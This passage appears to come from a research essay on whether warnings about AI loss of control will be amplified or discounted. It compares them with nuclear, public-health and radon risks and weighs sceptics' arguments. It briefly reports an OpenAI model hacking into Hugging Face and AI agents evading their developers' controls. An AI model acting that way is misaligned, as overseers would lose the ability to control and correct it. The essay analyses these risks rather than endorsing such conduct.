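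Companies that had nothing to do with an accident can suffer for it too. In another of the paper's examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals were pleased until worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. The damage from an AI accident could spread in the same way. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that people use "AI" as the name of a single thing when it covers very different technologies. If that is right, one chatbot company's failure could damage trust in software that helps doctors find tumours.

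The death toll from Three Mile Island cannot by itself establish that the reaction to the accident was excessive, though it is often described that way. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that amplification can correct technical assessments that leave out real harms, such as lost confidence in institutions. The accident also showed that trained operators could lose control of a reactor, which was worth knowing before a worse accident happened. But the reaction weakened a major long-term source of energy, and a full assessment has to include what people used in its place.

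The comparison with Three Mile Island has limits. That accident left a wrecked reactor, frightened the neighbours and raised fears that a hydrogen bubble would explode. An AI system that copied itself to an outside server might leave nothing to photograph, and the public could learn of it months later from a technical report. The nuclear accident also drew on an existing fear of atomic bombs. AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, though many films have portrayed it as dangerous.

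### Robots in fiction

The idea that machines might turn on their makers is older than the computer. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", tells of artificial workers who rebel and wipe out humanity. Hilliard and colleagues say that films such as *I, Robot* (2004) have fuelled "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday. Their evidence is that almost 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But asking for a temporary pause is hardly hysteria, and they do not show that the signatories got their opinions from films. Two of the three authors work for Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, and the paper's proposed remedies include AI assurance and monitoring.

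Martin Rees feared the opposite, that films about the end of the world would make real warnings harder to believe. Both effects could occur, at different steps of the process that SARF describes. A picture of a killer robot may help persuade an editor to run a story, and then lead readers to treat it as entertainment. Luccioni and LaCroix report that protesters carry posters of killer robots, some resembling the Terminator, so the imagery evidently appeals to people who are already hostile to AI. Rees's fear fits better with the finding that messages about extinction mobilise people least. However, that test compared different subjects, such as jobs and extinction, so it could not isolate the effect of fiction. A direct test would give people the same warning with and without robot imagery, and then ask how likely and how serious they think the danger is.

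Fiction may do more to amplify warnings once a real incident has happened. *The China Syndrome*, a film about safety cover-ups at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island, and there is little sign that it made people take the real emergency less seriously. A film about AI might likewise give its audience a way to interpret a real incident, but it could also make them fear the wrong thing. Hilliard and colleagues note that some lay people equate AI with robots. People who expect the danger to come from robots may pay little attention to software that evades its overseers, or to officials who gradually stop checking its decisions.

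### Hostility to AI as a moral panic

People who expect an overreaction worry about what society would lose. Hilliard and colleagues fear that a dystopian view of AI will discourage people from using it for things like more accurate cancer diagnosis and earlier detection of plant disease. Rules made out of fear may also stay in force after the fear has passed.

Luccioni and LaCroix go further and argue that the reaction to AI has become a moral panic. Sociologists use this term when a group or condition comes to symbolise a threat to society's values and the outrage far exceeds the harm. In Stanley Cohen's classic account, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the culprits, experts propose remedies, and the authorities respond with measures that often outlast the panic. The culprits usually belong to a marginalised group. Luccioni and LaCroix call the AI version inverted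 because the leading alarmists are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build AI, and the culprit is an imaginary, all-powerful machine. They argue that the alarm works as marketing, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful.

They treat public protests over lost jobs, the taking of artists' work, and data centres' use of electricity and water as responses to real harms. They object that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, can justify licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford, and lets those companies escape blame. In their view, the Hugging Face incident should have counted as a security failure by OpenAI, but it became a story about the unpredictable quirks of "rogue" AI.

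Their point about vague language is a good one, and it weakens the argument that the backlash against AI proves warnings are amplified. Hostility to AI can grow even if nobody acts on the warning about loss of control. A town that blocks a data centre to protect its water supply, for example, has done little to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

The charge of moral panic is less convincing when applied to the warning about loss of control, because it depends on comparing the outrage with the actual harm, and experts disagree enormously about how much harm to expect. Calling the danger speculative does not settle that disagreement. Neither does pointing to the industry's motive, since a profitable claim can still be true, and Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of an existential risk. Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that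 alarm distracts people from present harms, but a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, summarised by the University of Zurich (2025), found that people exposed to apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to existing problems.

### Predictions and possible refutations

If warnings about AI are going to be amplified, we would expect an incident that kills nobody to cause a lasting rise in concern and to hurt the whole industry. We would also expect voters to push governments to go further than most experts advise. The American voters who said in a survey that they wanted slower development than the experts did are an early sign of this, but saying so required no sacrifice.

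Strict new rules would be a proportionate response, not amplification, if experts with a middling view of the danger considered them about right. Anyone who predicts amplification therefore needs to say which experts' assessments they are using and what response would count as excessive.

The position would look weak if people became less worried as they grew used to AI, or if further resignations and escapes barely changed laws and companies' plans. Its defenders could always reply that the fear is latent and the right trigger has not yet come, so they should name a trigger in advance. One reasonable choice is an AI agent that evades its developer's controls and dominates the news for several weeks without killing anyone. If no major government imposed costly new requirements on the industry within two years of such an event, the comparison with Three Mile Island would have failed.

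## The case that discounting the warnings is reasonable

People who discount warnings about AI think a weak response to them would be good judgement. If they are right, calling that response attenuation would be a mistake. They argue that the people giving the warnings are poor forecasters, that the warnings also serve as advertising, that nobody has said clearly what the danger is, or that the subject distracts from harms already under way. Few of them claim that an AI catastrophe is impossible.

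### Insiders as forecasters

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that both were sincere but objects that the media treated them as authorities because they work in the industry. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to the incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face. Ball replies that anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge, and that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number.

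In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. In this account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions outsiders cannot understand, and claiming that those inventions could kill everyone adds to the myth. The history of the idea doesn't fit this very well, because the companies may have spread the story but did not invent it. Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned about AI years ago and did not run AI companies. Sebastian Benthall (2026), another sceptic, notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that such worries helped motivate many founders of AI labs in the first place.

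Ball also thinks working in AI makes people worse at predicting it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tally of 12 prominent predictions, gives this some support. Of the five that had come due by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included a prediction by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about AI replacing radiologists and one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a very small sample, and the site chose predictions that were widely publicized.

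In a larger comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the opposite mistake. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

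Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI agents had found. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

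Even a forecast that looked extreme came fairly close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

Todd's scoring answers only part of Ball's objection. The forecasts were about test scores, revenue and the economy, so someone who correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly may still be wrong that it will escape human control. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so its consequences may lag well behind its capabilities. But the results weaken one reason for discounting the warnings, which is that insiders wildly exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive. They also make it harder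 to rely on superforecasters, whose low estimates of extinction risk may partly reflect an expectation of slow progress.

Ball is right that nobody can calculate a figure like 10% from past frequencies. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) responds to this kind of complaint with the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 because cold weather had affected seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, and managers overruled them. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Still, as Price acknowledges, they had designed the system whose failure they predicted. They could name the part that would fail and explain why, which AI researchers cannot yet do for human extinction. A poorly supported number should make people less certain how large the risk is, but unless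 they have a separate reason to think the risk is low, it could as easily be above 10% as below.

### Warnings that also sell the product

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Serazio thinks talk of extinction helps the companies by making their technology sound powerful.

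This is more careful than calling the warnings a marketing trick, because it allows that the risks may be real. But Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies prefer not to sell AI with talk of doom. Investors might respond to different messages than the general public does, but Serazio offers no evidence that talk of extinction has raised any company's share price.

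Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the alarm had raised investment either. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the alarm. They also note that companies with dangerous products, such as tobacco firms, have usually played down the danger. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so this group has a side in the argument too.

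Commercial motives are a good reason to give less weight to what AI companies say about their own products, but not to discount everyone who agrees with them. Many of the academics who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk have no such motive, and Hinton left Google that year to criticise the industry freely.

### An unspecified hazard

Benthall's complaint is that nobody has properly defined the danger. One standard way to analyse a risk is to multiply three things:

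risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could damage, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Here the exposure is clear enough, since it is everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later. But "AI" is far too broad to be a hazard. Benthall considers a narrower version from the computer scientist Cal Newport, roughly AI agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools, and asks how long those periods are and how dangerous the tools are.

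How vulnerable we are depends on how the harm would happen. If AI helped someone design a virus that could kill everybody, the direct hazard would be the virus, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether such a virus is possible. If it is, someone might eventually create it without AI, and AI would only make that happen sooner. Benthall therefore thinks that people who take this threat seriously should demand better public health institutions and laws that deter anyone from making one.

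These would be sensible precautions, but if they take ten years to put in place, bringing the date forward matters a great deal. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI could also give many more people the knowledge to make a weapon. Each of those people adds to the chance that someone will make one.

Benthall's argument is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Unlike a virus, which cannot look for the country with the worst hospitals, an AI system working against its overseers could look for whatever they had left undefended. Assessing one route to disaster at a time might miss this. Benthall treats AI domination as a separate question and wants social scientists to study it, for instance by asking how easily people could sabotage AI's supply of energy and components.

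*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction because it depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. Even a superintelligent system would therefore have reason to keep people alive. It could manage without them only once mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation were automated, and it could kill on a huge scale only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. People could intervene at each step towards either. Three of the paper's four authors are academics, and the other is a vice president at Google.

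Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because an AI system much more capable than people might earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, or persuade them to help it. They have more confidence in checkpoints before anyone builds such a system. But a checkpoint only helps if people notice it and act, so this argument doesn't show that muted warnings are harmless.

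Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This supports the sceptics' view that the cause was poor security rather than an uncontrollable machine, but it is also an example of people missing a checkpoint.

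### Attention for present harms

Ball wants urgent laws against the harms AI already causes, including fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Talk of extinction may obscure these harms, whether or not anyone intends it to. Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, so making extinction a global priority must leave less of both for other problems. They support some research on extinction, and object only to ranking extinction from AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

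Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be.

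The catastrophic headlines made people consider AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

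In the second experiment, by contrast, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent distraction from present harms, although they cannot exclude a small one.

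These ratings measure concern, not the priority that Richards and colleagues are worried about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open how warnings of extinction affect funding and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues offer a few examples from politics. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks. These examples don't show what would have happened if nobody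 had mentioned extinction, but they give little sign that talk of extinction has crowded out all other concerns.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential risks worse. If so, some measures against present harms would also reduce those risks.

### Choosing cases from history

People who fear that society will ignore warnings about AI often cite earlier warnings that it ignored, such as those about asbestos. These cases are famous because the warnings proved right. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, 10 of which are right, and society ignores five of those 10 and 80 of the other 90. A historian who collects disasters that followed an ignored warning will find only the five cases in which the warning was right. But society ignored 85 warnings, and only 6% of them were right. Collections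 of disasters can show how people come to ignore a sound warning, but not how likely the next ignored warning is to be sound.

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the EU's European Environment Agency, is a well-known collection of case studies, all of them about warnings that were ignored. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 second volume, recounts that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but received no suitable ones. The agency itself acknowledged the gap. A fairer history would include four kinds of case.

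| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People heeded it** | Ozone depletion: governments restricted the chemicals responsible | Swine flu in 1976: the United States vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came |
| **People ignored it** | Asbestos: hundreds of thousands of people died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling it | MMR vaccine and autism: health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link |

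In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict CFCs. Nobody can count the skin cancers this agreement prevented, so any estimate of its benefit has to come from a model of what would have happened without it.

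The swine flu programme began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 and one of them died. They had a new strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner explain that scientists had good reasons to worry. New strains tended to appear in small numbers late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. Two theories about flu cycles also suggested that an epidemic was due. President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

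One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this option. Some members reportedly thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. Tests on monkeys and on six British volunteers then suggested the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. Officials suspended it in December, after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The programme cost roughly $124 million, and lawsuits probably added another $100 million.

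Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, even with hindsight, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. The warning was credible even though it turned out to be a false alarm. The committee's worse mistake was probably not considering a cheaper, reversible response.

The MMR case shows that officials can ignore a warning that others heed. After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, enough British parents refused the vaccine for vaccination rates to fall.

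### When prevention succeeds

The year 2000 computer bug is hard to place in the table. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900 and failed or given wrong results. Companies and governments spent heavily on finding and correcting these programs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That could have been because the repairs worked or because the danger had been a false alarm, as many people concluded. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the EEA considered the bug a possible false alarm for future study.

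Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared less than the United States and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had made for all their customers. Probably the bug was real but some of the spending was unnecessary.

Successful precautions against losing control of AI would be even harder to recognise. If developers adopted strict safeguards and no system escaped, sceptics could say that none would have escaped anyway. A comparison like the one between Italy and the United States would require some developers to go without safeguards, which would be too dangerous to try if the danger is as grave as the warnings suggest.

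### The review of alleged false alarms

The EEA tried to fill the gap in its first volume with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, who searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national reviews, and then at individual studies. Only four of the 88 cases met the definition.

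| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between one risk and another | 6 | Nitrites, which preserve meat but can form carcinogens |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the safety of eating irradiated food, and the crop disease Southern corn leaf blight. The 28 real risks include radon, aflatoxins, global warming, and the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had called overblown.

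Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. The first conclusion goes further than their evidence. They examined 88 alleged false alarms, most of them taken from a few books by critics of regulation, and found that four were in fact false alarms. That measures how often the allegations were right, not how often warnings are wrong. They also didn't count ignored warnings by the same method.

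Hansen and Tickner's definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. For example, the international agency that classifies carcinogens had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. Among the decided cases, 28 alarms were real and four were false, or one false alarm in eight. If all 32 undecided cases also proved false, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. The definition also leaves out alarms that did damage without any regulation, such as the MMR scare. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

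The review is better evidence against sceptics' careless use of history. A list of supposed panics may contain many real dangers, including some that look minor only because people acted on them.

### From 10% to 1%

People can discount a warning heavily without dismissing it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) distinguishes people who deny that AI is dangerous from those who accept some danger but doubt its extent, and opposes both views. Ball is hard to place, but Serazio, Benthall, and Richards and colleagues belong mainly to the second group.

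Suppose a sceptic hears an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, decides that the forecasters are biased and overconfident, and cuts it to 1%. To see what this changes, consider a safety measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, whether that risk is 10% or 1%. Its expected benefit is the probability of catastrophe, times one tenth, times the eight billion people who would die, times the value of saving each life. Suppose that value is only $100,000, although American regulators put it at over $10 million.

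| Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Most the measure should cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $8 trillion |
| 1% | 8 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in 80,000 | 10,000 | $1 billion |

The discount affects whether expensive measures are justified. Someone who believes the 10% estimate should accept a measure that costs $3 trillion, perhaps a long worldwide pause in AI development, while the sceptic should reject it. But both should accept a measure that costs a few billion dollars, such as a large programme of independent testing, if it would work as well as the example assumes. To reject even a $1 billion measure of this kind, the sceptic would have to put the risk below 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which some writers have cited to calm fears about AI, is about 300 times higher.

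Price reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with other technologies. Engineers put the chance of disaster on each Space Shuttle launch at roughly one in 100, while NASA's managers said they aimed for one in 100,000. Commercial flights have about one serious accident in 10 million, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit for a technology that threatens the species. The comparison is loose because it sets a single flight against a decade of AI, but a 1% risk is far above what people accept from an airline.

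Richards and colleagues object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They add that society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could cause human extinction. But the example uses no infinite values, and 1% is not a tiny probability. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any decade is about one in 10 million. The comparison would justify neglecting AI only if the risk from AI were similarly remote.

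The more serious weakness is the assumption that the measure works. If it removed only one part in 10,000 of the risk, a 1% chance of catastrophe would not justify spending even $1 billion on it. The example also leaves out any harm the measure might do, such as delaying a medical discovery, and the value of future generations, which would count in the measure's favour. Benthall's complaint is strongest here, because it is hard to know what a precaution would achieve when nobody has specified the hazard. But that is a reason to fund research to specify the hazard, and such research would cost very little compared with $800 billion. A government that accepted the sceptic's 1% and did not fund even this research would be neglecting the warning by its own estimate.

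## Whether people respond to a danger without visible victims

One of the main reasons to expect people to neglect warnings about AI is that the harm is invisible, and radon is a good test of that idea. Radon is a gas that forms when uranium in rock and soil decays. It disperses outdoors, but it also seeps into houses through floor drains and cracks in the foundations and can build up in basements and poorly ventilated rooms. Its decay products stick to the lining of the lungs and give off alpha particles, which can damage DNA and cause cancer decades later.

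The first strong evidence came from uranium miners, who breathed far more radon than householders do and died of lung cancer unusually often. The World Health Organization recognised radon as a carcinogen in 1988, as Vázquez-Herrero, García-Orosa and López-García (2025) note in *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*. To find out whether the lower levels in houses were also dangerous, researchers compared the homes of people who had lung cancer with the homes of similar people who did not. The risk turned out to rise by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

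Health Canada's *Radon* (2025) estimates that radon kills about 3,200 Canadians a year. Car accidents, carbon monoxide and house fires together kill about 2,300. But doctors cannot tell which lung cancer patients would have stayed healthy without radon, so the estimate is based on how much radon people breathe and how much it raises their risk.

### How few households test for radon

Statistics Canada's *Radon* (2025) reports that 58% of Canadian households had heard of radon in 2023, up from 45% in 2013. Among households outside apartment blocks, 62% had heard of it and 12% had tested their home.

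When Statistics Canada published its 2021 results, it specified that the 9% testing rate covered only households that had heard of radon. If it calculated the 2023 rate of 12% in the same way, only about 7% of all households had tested.

| Step | Published figure | What it is a share of | Households per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of radon | 62% | Households outside apartment blocks | 62 |
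| Had tested for it | 12% | Households that had heard of it | About 7 |
| Had found a problem | 13% | Households that had tested | About 1 |
| Had done something about it | Under 30% | Households with high results in a 2015 study | Under 0.3 |

The last row is the roughest estimate, because it applies an older finding from Health Canada to the 2023 figures. Owners have found a radon problem in one in 100 homes, but many more homes have one. The University of Calgary's *Growing number of Canadian households contain dangerous levels of radon gas* puts nearly 18% of Canadian homes at or above the official limit of 200 becquerels per cubic metre.

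Concern about radon is also more common than action. In *Residents' perceptions of radon health risks*, Khan and Chreim (2019) cite a survey of the Ottawa-Gatineau area in which 32% of people expressed some concern about radon, 12% had tested for it and 3% had done something to reduce it.

### Why radon causes so little concern

People cannot see, smell or taste radon, and they can live with it for decades without symptoms. Hevey (2017), in *Radon Risk and Remediation*, writes that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember someone it harmed, and hardly anyone can remember a person who died from radon. They also tend to fear technological hazards more than natural ones, such as radon. Vázquez-Herrero and colleagues write that radon provokes no outrage because it has no obvious culprit. In their survey of Spanish residents, 75% wrongly believed that living away from polluting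 factories could reduce the risk from radon.

Homeowners usually have to pay for the repairs themselves, and tenants depend on their landlords for them. One of the 35 people whom Khan and Chreim interviewed thought the repairs could cost up to $4,000. Others worried that a high reading would make their house harder to sell, and an owner who never tests has no reading to disclose to a buyer. But cost cannot be the whole explanation. In one study cited by Hevey, fewer than 40% of residents in a high-radon area accepted a free test.

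A householder also has to complete 17 steps by Hevey's count, from noticing the information to testing again after the repair. If 90% of the people who reached each step completed it, only about one in six would complete them all.

People take cues from their neighbours. In an Irish area where one house had radon at 245 times the national reference level, residents said they had not tested their homes because others in the community had not. This resembles the experiment in which students stayed in a smoke-filled room because nobody else reacted. However, the neighbours may have been unworried rather than hiding their alarm.

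Personal contact can also encourage action. Some of Khan and Chreim's interviewees became more worried after someone they could identify with got lung cancer, and several parents tested for radon because their children slept in the basement. In the Spanish survey, people who had seen news about radon knew more about it, but taking protective measures was more strongly associated with local and personal communication. This evidence comes from interviews and correlations, so it doesn't prove that contact caused anyone to act.

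Still, the large differences between places suggest that invisibility alone does not determine how many people respond to a danger. In 2023 the radon testing rate was 19% in New Brunswick and 7% in British Columbia. Local programmes can reach people even when there is no visible victim to alarm them. In 2025 the town of Grand Bay-Westfield, New Brunswick, took part in a scheme that gives communities 100 free test kits, and 28 of the 100 participating households had radon above the limit, according to NCCEH's *Raising radon awareness and taking action*.

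### A grave threat to somebody else

Antibiotic resistance also harms people in ways that are hard to see. Bacteria that survive a drug multiply and spread, so heavy use of antibiotics makes later infections harder to treat. Ancillotti, Eriksson and colleagues held four focus groups with 23 Swedes in late 2016 for *Public awareness and individual responsibility needed for judicious use of antibiotics* (2018). All the participants thought resistance could have terrible consequences, but they did not think it likely to affect them. They associated the danger with imported meat and with countries where people take antibiotics more freely, such as Thailand. Many compared resistance to climate change, and one said it was not immediate like a tsunami.

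Twenty-three people are too few to represent Sweden, and the researchers showed each group a short film about resistance partway through, which may have made the threat seem more serious. But Hevey cites research that found the same attitude to radon among residents of high-radon areas in Ireland and the United States, who thought the gas threatened others more than themselves. Polling people only on how serious these dangers are would not reveal this attitude.

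Sweden shows that a country can still act on a danger without visible victims. It began a national programme against antibiotic resistance in 1994, and Ancillotti and colleagues credit early commitments of this kind with a fall in antibiotic use that started in the 1990s. Swedes now take fewer oral antibiotics than people in other European countries. Specialists could achieve much of this without public outrage, because patients need a doctor's prescription for antibiotics. Visible victims may therefore matter more for rousing the public than for persuading officials who already understand the danger. The same could be true of AI, since a few governments and companies could do a great deal without a mass movement, but only if they wanted to.

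### What AI shares with radon

Loss of control of AI has some of the features that make radon easy to ignore, but not all of them.

| Feature | Radon | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the senses | None | Usually none for people outside the company that runs the system |
| Delay before harm | Decades | Unknown, and possibly very short |
| Origin | Natural | Identifiable companies |
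| Record of past deaths | Long enough to calculate the risk | None comparable |
| Test for the danger | A cheap kit | Experiments that may not apply outside the laboratory |
| Who pays for prevention | Usually the householder | Mainly developers, and customers who wait longer or pay more |

The most important difference between AI and a natural hazard like radon is probably that people make AI. People in New Jersey fought contaminated soil from a paint factory but ignored the natural radon under their own houses. An AI disaster, like the soil, would have someone to blame, so people may be more willing to act on the danger.

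The way people talk about AI may also make it more frightening. Hevey cites an experiment in which people felt more threatened when they read that radon "invades" homes than when they read that it "seeps" into them. "Invades" is a figure of speech when applied to a gas, but an AI agent that gets around its operators' controls does take a series of steps towards a goal. Reporters will therefore use active verbs without prompting from campaigners.

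The lack of past deaths, however, makes warnings about AI less persuasive. Radon researchers could count deaths among miners and use them to estimate the risk to everyone else. AI agents have already evaded controls without causing a catastrophe, but nobody can use those incidents to calculate the chance of one. If the worst form of loss of control is permanent, a comparable record of harm would come too late. People who warn about AI therefore have weaker evidence than radon researchers had, and even the radon evidence persuaded few households to test.

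### The votes on data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, are a very visible part of the industry. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about them in 10 states, including 21 measures in Ohio, and sided against data centres in 40, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures, of which 46 went against data centres, and found that the restrictive side typically won about 77% of the vote. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

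Many of the measures had practical consequences. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Ohio towns that banned all data centres and others that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Residents of Piqua, also in Ohio, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion data centre for Meta. Towns that turn down data centres may lose jobs and tax revenue, so these votes went beyond expressing concern.

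Voters' objections were concrete. Trapnell mentions water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. News From The States' *'We don't want it'* (2026) describes a resident of Springdale, Pennsylvania, showing reporters houses roughly 100 feet from a planned site, close enough that people living there don't need an expert to explain what might go wrong.

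### Visible harms or easy votes

The results might reflect how easy it is to hold a local vote more than they reflect visibility. One campaign described in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) needed only 1,122 valid signatures. In Mason, Michigan, 700 signatures were enough to make the council repeal its data-centre rules without a public vote. American towns can also decide what developers build on their land, but they have no similar power over how a company in California tests its models, and the United States does not hold national referendums.

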